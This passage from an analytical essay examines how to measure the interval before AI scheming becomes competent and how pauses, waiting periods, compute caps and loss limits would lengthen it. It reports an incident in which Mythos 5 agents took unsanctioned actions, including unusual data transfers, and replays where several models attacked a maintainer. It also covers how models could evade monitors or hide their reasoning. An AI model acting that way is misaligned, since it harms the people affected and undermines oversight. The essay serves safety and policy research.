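| Superhuman | 24 | 10⁵¹ | 2041 | 2035 |

Strawberry Calm states that its original dates follow current scaling, and that progress could reach 6 OOMs a year once AI has automated research, or slow down if hardware runs short. The original dates for the last two levels are therefore not necessarily its forecast. The step from "Professional" to "Best human" covers six OOMs, which would take four years at the current 1.5 OOMs a year but could take one year at 6. If the pace climbed gradually from 1.5 to 6 over the step, it would take 1.85 years, as in the earlier example.

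The acceleration may also start well before the "Professional" level. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI finishes on its own, with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. If the pace rose steadily from 1.5 to 6 OOMs a year over the first 12 OOMs, models would reach "Professional" in less than four years rather than eight.

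The generation names have held up even less well. The table puts "GPT-6" in 2029, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. At the table's pace, developers would have covered about 2.5 OOMs between the start of 2025 and that release, and only five at twice that pace, so the release doesn't mean that the field crossed six OOMs three years early.

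Part of the gap probably comes from how OpenAI names its models. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 2.7 OOMs apart, which is close to the table's three per generation. GPT-6 Astra came out about 13 months after GPT-5, which at 1.5 OOMs a year is a step of 1.6 OOMs. Either OpenAI was moving almost twice as fast as the table assumes, or it used the next whole number for a smaller step. Later names don't measure distance any better. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol less than four weeks after Astra and described it as having nearly the same intelligence at a fifth of the price.

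The table also converts OOMs into human ability, but this conversion erred in the opposite direction. It gives the "GPT-6" level an IQ equivalent of 50 and ranks it about ten-billionth among humans, which is below everyone alive. The real GPT-6 Astra has probably used far less effective compute than the table allots to that level, yet its results in mathematics are much better than an IQ of 50 would suggest. Strawberry Calm called all these conversions very rough.

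These mismatches affect how to read the paper's estimates of when scheming might begin. The paper gives an 18% chance that scheming starts at the "GPT-6" level, meaning a system six OOMs beyond the models of 2025, not the product OpenAI released under that name. Readers can reuse the estimate by keeping the OOMs and recalculating the dates from the current pace.

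## What a pause buys in each unit

Developers and governments can try to lengthen the interval as well as predict it. A six-week pause doesn't necessarily make the interval six weeks longer, because some research usually continues during the pause. The effect depends on which activity stops and whether it stops once or repeatedly.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a training delay and called for new legislation (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make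 up a trained model). He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also describes a waiting period that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The essay proposes a law with a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The aim is to avoid creating AI systems that build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

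METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a 14-day wait is barely enough. An investigation as long as the twelve-week one into the July incident would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

### What the models predict

The AI Futures Project has modeled all three measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much the waits would delay superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

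| Wait before a new model may do capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two analyses broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the same project's modeling. Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions.

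These assumptions make the waiting period look more effective than it might be. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment, and the announcement includes no similar commitment from its rivals. If another company leads the field without waiting, Anthropic's wait may not delay the first competent schemer.

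### Why a short wait can outweigh a longer delay

During the training delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have. Suppose the delayed model would have made research 7% faster (an invented figure). A 42-day delay would then lose them a little under three days of progress.

The cost of the training delay comes once, while the cost of the waiting period comes back with every new model. Each model also reaches the researchers later than it otherwise would, which slows work on its successor. If a wait of w days applies to every improvement, and better AI researchers cause all the acceleration, the total delay is approximately

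delay ≈ w × ln(R)

where R is how many times faster research becomes over the period. If research becomes four times as fast, a 14-day wait costs about 19 days. The recurring wait overtakes the six-week delay in the example once research is just over a fifth faster than at the start. Gould and Bostock used a full takeoff model instead of this formula, but their 37 days is what the formula gives if research becomes about 14 times as fast on the way to superintelligence.

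By the same formula, waiting adds no delay if research doesn't accelerate. R is then 1, because the newest model is no better at research than the one it replaces. Even if research accelerates rapidly, it continues with the best model that has completed its wait, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind the newest.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the benefit differently. He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations before it can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing happens during each wait, so six 14-day waits give 84 days. He calls this optimistic, and it probably is. If each generation doubled the pace of research, the older model would still do half as much during each wait as the new one would have, and the total would be 42 days.

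### The same pauses in other units

This example uses the earlier invented interval of six OOMs. The pace rises from 1.5 to 6 OOMs a year, a new public generation comes out every six months, and 1,000 people do the research. Without a pause, the interval lasts 1.85 years. For the table, the whole rise in pace is assumed to come from better AI researchers.

| Measure | Added time | Added generations | Added OOMs | Added human researcher-years |
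|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 3 days | Almost none | 0 | 8 |
| 14-day wait for every model | 19 days | 0.1 | 0 | 50 |
| 60-day wait for every model | 76 days | 0.4 | 0 | 210 |
| A limit that halves the pace throughout | 1.85 years | 3.7 | 0 | 1,850 |

None of these measures adds OOMs to the interval, because none changes how capable a model must be to escape today's oversight. The interval grows in OOMs only if people use the extra time to improve that oversight. A two-month delay that produces a much better monitor could therefore lengthen the interval by more than two months, but without any such improvement it adds only the time in the table.

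The training delay looks more valuable when measured by the work people can do before one particular model exists. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 65 researcher-years of usable safety labor a year, a six-week delay provides about 7.5 researcher-years before training begins. But it adds only about half a researcher-year to the interval, because it postpones competent scheming by three days.

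A delay can even reduce the number of public generations in the interval. If it holds back a model's release by six weeks but the first competent schemer by only three days, the model could come out after the schemer instead of just before it. Outsiders would then have one fewer model to learn from during the interval.

### Limits on compute

In August 2026, before Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project described several ways the US government could slow AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, so progress might jump when the pause ended.

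A less drastic version would set minimums of perhaps 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Companies would publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide which research counts as safety. A company that used this compute to build stronger models would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5% while regulators learn whether this works. Its modeling assumes that capability research equal to another 5% of compute gets through anyway.

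The customer minimum also has a loophole, because a company could learn from its customers' use of its models. The project would therefore ban companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, later proposed limiting capability research directly. They estimate that capping it at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI research rapidly speeds itself up, by about a year. In their illustrative company, capability research uses 64% of compute before the cap, so the cap would remove more than three quarters of it. The effect is much larger than that of Anthropic's waiting period because the cap takes this compute from both experiments and AI researchers, while the waiting period only means that the company uses slightly older models as researchers.

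Compute limits lengthen the interval more when it is measured in safety labor than in any other unit, provided that some of the compute goes to safety. The interval lasts longer, and each month of it contains more safety research. Reserving at least 25% of compute for safety would also let safety teams run large experiments that they might otherwise have to skip.

A laboratory can add safety labor without lengthening the interval. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can take extra safety compute from its customers or its capability research. Taking it from customers raises the labor count without changing the dates of new capabilities, while taking it from capability research also moves those dates. In Gan's baseline, an early burst of safety research using compute taken from customers reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75%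 to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research reduces the chance by at most one more percentage point.

If that is right, estimators who measure only calendar time will miss most of the benefit. But Gan's result depends on how readily compute turns into useful safety knowledge, and so far AI agents are much better at safety problems with a clear score than at choosing what to study. Where people have to choose what to study, a longer interval may help more than extra chips.

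### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project's other main option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In early December 2026, the rule would have excluded Claude Fable 5 but allowed Claude Opus 4.6. The 1.8-fold speed-up between those two models in METR's pilot gives some idea of how much speed companies would lose.

A wait stated in months covers more capability as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every 89 days, a nine-month-old model is about three doublings behind. At the rough late-2026 estimate of 45 days, it is about six doublings behind, although a rule this strict would itself slow the doubling. A freeze instead bars models above a fixed capability from AI research, however old they are.

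The rule adds calendar time, but its benefit could be even greater when measured in public generations. Companies would probably release a model to the public before they could use it in their own research, which reverses the usual order. Outsiders would then have months to find its faults before it helped build a successor. The rule would also delay when models can sabotage AI research or pass their aims on to the next model, a benefit specific to scheming that a count of months doesn't measure.

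Enforcement is harder than for a compute limit because auditors would have to judge whether each use of a model counted as AI research, and companies could exploit exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a design for shorter waits that is easier to check. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and may use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait would begin at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90, because some faults appear only after long use or when many agents work together.

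Under this design, developers may keep training the model while they wait. Blocking further training would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also create an overhang, in which methods improve while nobody trains with them, so the next model is a larger jump. But the design bars all internal use apart from safety testing, so safety researchers would lose the new model's help. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids this loss because it restricts only capabilities research.

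### Where the extra time falls

Compute limits and waiting periods add time in different parts of the interval. A limit that halves the pace of progress doubles the length of every stage, so it adds most of the time where progress was already slow. In the six-OOM example, two thirds of the added time falls in the first three OOMs.

A waiting period slows progress more at later doublings if each doubling comes faster than the last. In Chan and colleagues' scenario for fully automated research, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and the tenth takes about 12 days. A 14-day wait would lengthen the first by about 10% and more than double the length of the tenth. The AI Futures Project likewise finds that its nine-month rule allows faster progress than its compute minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. The rule also has less effect if takeoff is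 slow, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly speed up its own development have less reason to oppose it.

The project would rather gain time late, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. In principle, it therefore prefers a fourth option, a ceiling on each company's monthly risk that outside assessors would enforce. This could hold development at a dangerous level for as long as necessary, but it depends on accurate, independent assessors, and compute shares are easier to check.

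In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favor compute caps over waiting periods but would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would have more effect later. Combining them seems right for scheming, because nobody knows whether AIs will become competent at it before or after they take over most AI research.

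### Scheming is not one of the modeled milestones

All these forecasts concern general capability, so an estimator can't just add 37 or 126 days to an interval that ends with competent scheming. The effect of a wait builds up with each new model. By Lifland's figures, a 14-day wait has added about two weeks by the time AI fully automates AI research. If competent scheming arrives before then, the wait will have added less than two weeks. A limit on compute would add more in that case, if it started early enough.

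The milestone dates are also uncertain by much more than the waits would move them. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the AI Futures model in which AI improves slowly at judging whether a good experimental score reflects real value. In this variant, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. The modeled delays still have some meaning despite this 20-month difference, since each compares two runs with the same assumptions and some errors cancel out. But the difference is a good reason to calculate a pause's effect under a slow takeoff as well as a fast one.

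### The dispute over pausing

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow capability development so that risk prevention can keep up. He rejects a complete stop because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up large benefits. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

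Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that halting and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder. He thinks it makes more sense to choose a speed and adjust it as security and institutions improve.

The critics mostly object that Anthropic's steps are too small. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whether or not its competitors agree, and he faults Amodei for making the longer wait depend on a law. Lifland welcomes the waiting period, partly as practice, but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the wider strategy of staying at the front to set an example, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and thinks the company's speed encourages others to race.

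Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the training delay was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend the time on later training anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, noted that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. If so, the move could matter more than the delay, because it would raise safety labor for as long as the researchers stayed.

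Competition from China limits how much time the US can gain by pausing alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the lead in months a poor guide. He argues that the real US advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, which will increasingly turn into research speed as AI does more of the work. The US could therefore slow down for a while and still speed up faster than China later, as long as export controls preserved the compute gap.

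## Choosing the unit that fits the safety response

In the earlier example, a 14-day waiting period added 19 days to the interval. Nineteen extra days is enough time to measure a new model's time horizon, but it makes almost no difference to getting a bill through Congress. Both how long the interval needs to be and which unit is best for measuring it depend on what people need to get done before it ends.

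### Finding the limiting input

The estimator should start by naming the response precisely enough that people could agree when it is finished. "Better monitoring" is too vague, but "a monitor that catches 90% of prompted escape attempts by the newest model" would do. The estimator then finds the limiting input, which is the one that would shorten the response most if doubled, measures the interval in that input, and compares the result with the amount the response needs.

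Suppose a company wants to search its old transcripts for signs of scheming. If doubling the number of AI agents would save a day, but doubling the number of people who read what the agents flag would save six weeks, then human reading time is the main constraint. An interval containing millions of agent-hours could still be too short for people to read the flagged material.

### Legislation

Legislation runs on calendar time, because elections, hearings and start dates don't move when AI improves faster. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. He worried that even the early steps policymakers were taking were at least a year behind the technology.

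Proposals can change a lot in a few months without any becoming law. In early June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte put forward a draft that proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Six months later, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on frontier AI, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws.

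Another of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, those measures would start around the end of 2028. The interval in the running example lasted 19 months, so a government that waited for crude scheming before acting would have had one month to draft and pass such a law. Time horizons that double every 89 days would grow about 70-fold in those 18 months, so the law would first apply to models very different from those its drafters knew.

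Legislators could act before the interval begins, but rules written before a risk has taken shape may burden companies and still miss the main danger. Amodei gives this as the reason for having held back in 2023 and 2024, and it is a good one. A reasonable compromise is to create a regulator and give it powers early, since that is the slow part, and let it choose thresholds as evidence comes in. Executive action can also be much faster than legislation. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

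### Incident investigation

The stages of AISI's response to the July 2026 incident took very different amounts of time. AISI detected unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. A week later, it reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs. On October 23, 87 days after detection, it published its findings on why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic took less time with its own cybersecurity incidents, publishing an alignment assessment on September 9, 41 days after it first disclosed them.

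Almost any interval is long enough for containment, but it may be too short for the slower stages of the response. The running example had time for six consecutive 87-day investigations. In the hypothetical six-OOM interval with a rising pace, models cover the second half of the distance in seven and a half months, enough time for only two.

AI already did some of the work in AISI's investigation by simulating the responses to the models' actions in the replays, but other steps depended on people and institutions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers at each read the full transcripts, while a larger group used redacted versions. The researchers also compiled 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for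 Claude, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. AISI was still sharing material with METR for an independent review, so the 87 days don't include outside confirmation.

More agents would have done little to speed up those steps, but some of the steps can happen before an incident. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If their terms of access cover incidents, the next investigation could start sooner.

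### Testing and retraining

Outsiders who find a fault in a released model usually have to wait for a later model to see it corrected, so it makes sense to measure testing and retraining in model generations. How many generations a correction takes depends on how quickly the fault is investigated and whether the first fix works.

The AISI replays suggest that faults can persist through several models. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked the maintainer in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Four were from Anthropic (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). Opus 5.5 did not attack, but it may have recognized the test, so Anthropic would need a more convincing simulation to know whether it had corrected the fault.

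A correction takes at least two generations, one that shows the fault and one that the developer trains differently. It takes a third if the findings arrive too late to influence the next model, as AISI's did for Opus 5.5, and a fourth if the first remedy fails. The running example spanned four or five generations, enough for one such correction and little more.

Counting generations is a good guide only while investigators can keep up with new releases. When releases come faster, calendar time can become the limit. If a new generation arrives every six weeks, two more will come out during a twelve-week investigation, and the correction will need at least four generations even if the first remedy works.

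### Commitments that developers make in advance

A developer can promise to run certain tests or tighten its security when its models reach a stated level. Such a promise works best when that level is measured in effective compute, loss or a capability score, because it then takes effect at the same level however quickly models get there.

Several early safety policies scheduled tests by effective compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for every sixfold increase. Over the 1.5 to 2 OOMs of the running example, testing at every doubling would have meant five or six rounds, compared with about two under the sixfold rule. Anthropic and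 Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. That would have meant six rounds in the same 19 months, so the three-month rule would have determined how often both companies tested.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the law require outside testing of every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. But Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because compute doesn't reflect gains in training efficiency.

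The trigger also has to come early enough for the developer to finish the response before the interval ends. Suppose a new monitoring system takes six months to build, and the interval is six OOMs long. At a steady 1.5 OOMs a year, the developer should start building 0.75 OOMs before the end. If the pace rises from 1.5 to 6 OOMs a year over the interval, it should start 2.5 OOMs before the end. If it still started only 0.75 OOMs before the end, it would have about seven weeks to do six months of work.

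### Alignment research

Alignment research runs mainly on labor, but some steps can't begin until others have finished. Suppose a research program needs W researcher-years of usable work, its longest chain of dependent steps takes S years, and the laboratory has L researcher-years of usable safety labor each year. Then

time needed ≥ the larger of W/L and S

Suppose the program needs 300 researcher-years and the chain takes one year. The hypothetical laboratory from earlier, with 65 usable researcher-years a year, would need about 4.6 years. Ten times as much labor would reduce W/L to less than six months, but the program would still take a year because of the chain. Once the laboratory has 300 usable researcher-years a year, adding agents wouldn't shorten the program any further.

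The length of the chain varies widely. Anthropic's agents have finished projects in two to five days on problems with a clear score. But nobody can test whether a safety technique still works on a smarter model until a developer has trained one, so that step might take a model generation.

The AISI replays included a short chain of this kind. Evidence about the maintainer failed to stop Mythos 5, so the researchers then tried an explicit instruction not to attack. Agents might have run each experiment faster, but the choice of the second depended on the result of the first.

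An estimator should therefore give the interval in both usable safety labor and calendar time, and compare the calendar time with how long the longest chain of steps would take. For a program that depends on testing new models, the number of model generations in the interval matters too.

### When a response needs several inputs

A response that needs several inputs can be finished during the interval only if enough of each input is available. Extra supply of one input helps only if it can replace another that is scarce. For each input, the estimator can divide the amount available by the amount needed. The lowest ratio shows roughly how much of the response will get done.

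After discovering that its first search for past incidents had missed one, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

Suppose a laboratory repeats a search of this size for each new public generation, and the interval contains four generations. The remaining numbers are invented. Claude spends one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts and passes one in a thousand to human reviewers, who spend 20 minutes on each. The laboratory has 1,000 agents running around the clock and seven reviewers who each work 2,000 hours a year.

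| Input | Hours needed for four generations | Hours available in 12 months | Hours available in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 613,000 | 8.8 million | 4.4 million |
| Human reviewers | 12,300 | 14,000 | 7,000 |

If the interval lasts a year, the reviewers can just about keep up. If progress is twice as fast and the same four generations arrive in six months, the agents still have seven times the hours they need, but the reviewers can finish only 57% of their work. An estimate in total labor would hide the reviewers' shortfall, because the agents supply more than 99% of the hours.

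The laboratory could tell Claude to pass on fewer transcripts, but it would then depend more on Claude's judgement, and checking that judgement also takes human time. If reviewers spent 1,000 hours reading 3,000 transcripts that Claude had cleared and found nothing wrong, the rate of missed cases could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 9,000 of 9.2 million transcripts. Random checks can show that Claude doesn't miss cases often, but they can't rule out a few serious misses. The risk is greater if the reviewing model might also be scheming.

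Hiring seven more reviewers would solve the problem in this example. But recruiting them and giving them access to sensitive transcripts takes months, so the laboratory would have to start hiring before the pace changed.

### How much time is enough

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He thinks extra time would have been much less useful in 2023, when models could not deceive people significantly or act coherently as agents. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a year is more useful after crude scheming begins than before, because researchers can then study models that scheme.

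Four to eight investigations as long as AISI's could be run one after another in one to two years. At the running example's rate of one generation every four to five months, roughly three to six public generations would be released in the same period. Amodei therefore seems to assume either that a handful of rounds of finding and correcting faults will be enough, or that AI can make each round much shorter. By Lifland's modeling, the waiting period Amodei proposes would provide at most about five months of that time.

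Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. He and Amodei disagree partly about the goal, since greatly reducing a risk could be much quicker than making it very small. But Amodei also believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, so they also disagree about what that would take. Lifland adds that the American lead over China is much shorter than the time required, so a long enough slowdown probably needs an international agreement.

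An estimate of "many years" is hard to assess without knowing which steps would take up the time. It is most plausible if much of the remaining work has to happen in sequence, or if people can't trust AI to do it.

Others expect AI labor to replace much of the time that safety research would need. Lifland calls AI companies' plans to speed up the research this way nebulous. The earlier formula for labor and pace shows what the plans would have to achieve. Suppose alignment would take ten years with today's usable safety labor, and λ again measures how well the work divides among more researchers.

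| Rise in usable safety labor | Time if λ is 0.5 | Time if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7 years | 5 years |
| Tenfold | 3.2 years | 1 year |
| Hundredfold | 1 year | 5 weeks |

AI labor can reduce ten years to one or two only if usable labor rises a great deal, and a tenfold rise is enough only if the work can also be done largely in parallel. The size of the rise depends partly on trust, because work that people can't verify may not be usable. The five-week figure isn't realistic because the formula leaves out the minimum time needed for sequential work, such as long training runs.

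AI agents already do well on problems with a clear score but are much worse at choosing what to study. Amodei's figure of a year or two therefore seems plausible for correcting faults like those in the July incident, which researchers can reproduce and measure. Lifland's doubts are better founded for aligning superintelligence, where some of the work has no clear score, though the evidence doesn't show how many years that would take.

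Both sides also need a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing progress. Those tools don't exist yet, and developing them is a response that takes time, so an estimator shouldn't assume that governments could impose a pause as soon as crude scheming appeared.

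### Pachocki's shared limits

Under Pachocki's shared limits on capability, developers would not have to decide how many years they need. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports his view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until laboratories have shared safety standards.

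His November proposal would have developers stop at each limit on loss and other measures until monitoring improved. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which he suggests a concrete milestone for passing the first limit, such as a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. By the time developers first use more capable models, he also wants shared norms in place for evaluating them and for attacking the arguments that they are safe.

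Suppose the first limit is a loss of 0.70, OpenAI's best model is at 0.76, and loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year. OpenAI would reach the limit in a little under five months. If the new monitor took 18 months to develop, OpenAI would then have to wait about 13 months, but if it took four months, OpenAI would not have to wait. If progress were twice as fast, OpenAI would reach the limit sooner and wait longer, but the monitor would still be ready before any model passed the limit.

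*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Laboratories' loss figures are hard to compare, loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Davidmanheim gives an example of the comparison problem. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which would make its models look closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test dataset.

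They worry more that developers could game the limit. A developer could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite and it would never appear to reach the limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a developer could use subtler ones, such as an odd tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token. To catch those, auditors would need to be able to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

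Like Kaplan, Larsen and colleagues worry that developers would find better algorithms while they waited, and that competitors could steal them. They think today's base models may already be good enough that further training could produce an AI that fully automates AI research, and that this AI could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still favor the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would like it more if it also limited the buildup of unused algorithms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he hopes the field can agree on common limits.

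For scheming, the choice of milestone matters even more than the choice of metric. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors could exist and still miss most scheming attempts. A better milestone would specify performance, such as catching 95% of attempts when testers tell the best model below the limit to evade the monitor. The next model would probably evade the monitor better, so developers should set the next limit close enough to the first that they can repeat the test before the 95% figure becomes unreliable.

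### A template for reporting an estimate

A complete estimate should define both ends of the interval, give a range in each unit and state the assumed pace. It should also name the safety response that the interval is supposed to leave time for. The table gives these details for the running example.

| Item | What to report | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Near end | Behavior, prompting, rate, oversight and type of date | Apollo's first suite, mostly with a goal given; no minimum rate; December 2024, when Apollo published it |
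| Far end | The same details | AISI incident, caught by human vigilance; July 2026, when AISI detected it; not shown to be competent scheming |
| Developers | One developer or the whole field | Several at the near end, Anthropic at the far end |
| Calendar time | Central figure and range | 19 months (13 to 28) |
| Public generations | Counting rule, central figure and range | Four or five (three to six), counting each doubling of the time horizon |
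| Effective compute | Range and source of the efficiency rate | 1.5 to 2 OOMs, at a sixfold efficiency gain each year |
| Loss and capability score | Change in each, and whose models | About 0.09 in loss at OpenAI; 19.8 ECI points for the field |
| Capability labor | Researcher-years and skill level, or an indirect measure | No direct count; about 27 months of progress at Anthropic's older pace (24 to 35) |
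| Safety labor | Usable researcher-years after checking | Unknown |
| Assumed pace | Rate, and when it changes | Anthropic's progress 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 |
| Response | Limiting input and amount needed | One investigation like AISI's; 87 days of calendar time |

The estimator should also decide in advance what would prompt a revision. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable:

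- The measured pace differs from the assumed pace by more than half for at least six months.
- A search of old transcripts finds an earlier case that meets the definition of either end.
- Developers install a much better monitor, or models start doing more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.
- A model escapes the stated oversight in a quarter of its attempts, which is halfway to the threshold for competence.
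- A developer reveals an internal model well ahead of the public ones.
- The response takes much longer in practice than the estimate allowed.

Every estimate also needs its own date, because the forecast Cotra made in January 2026 already differed from the measurements by early March.
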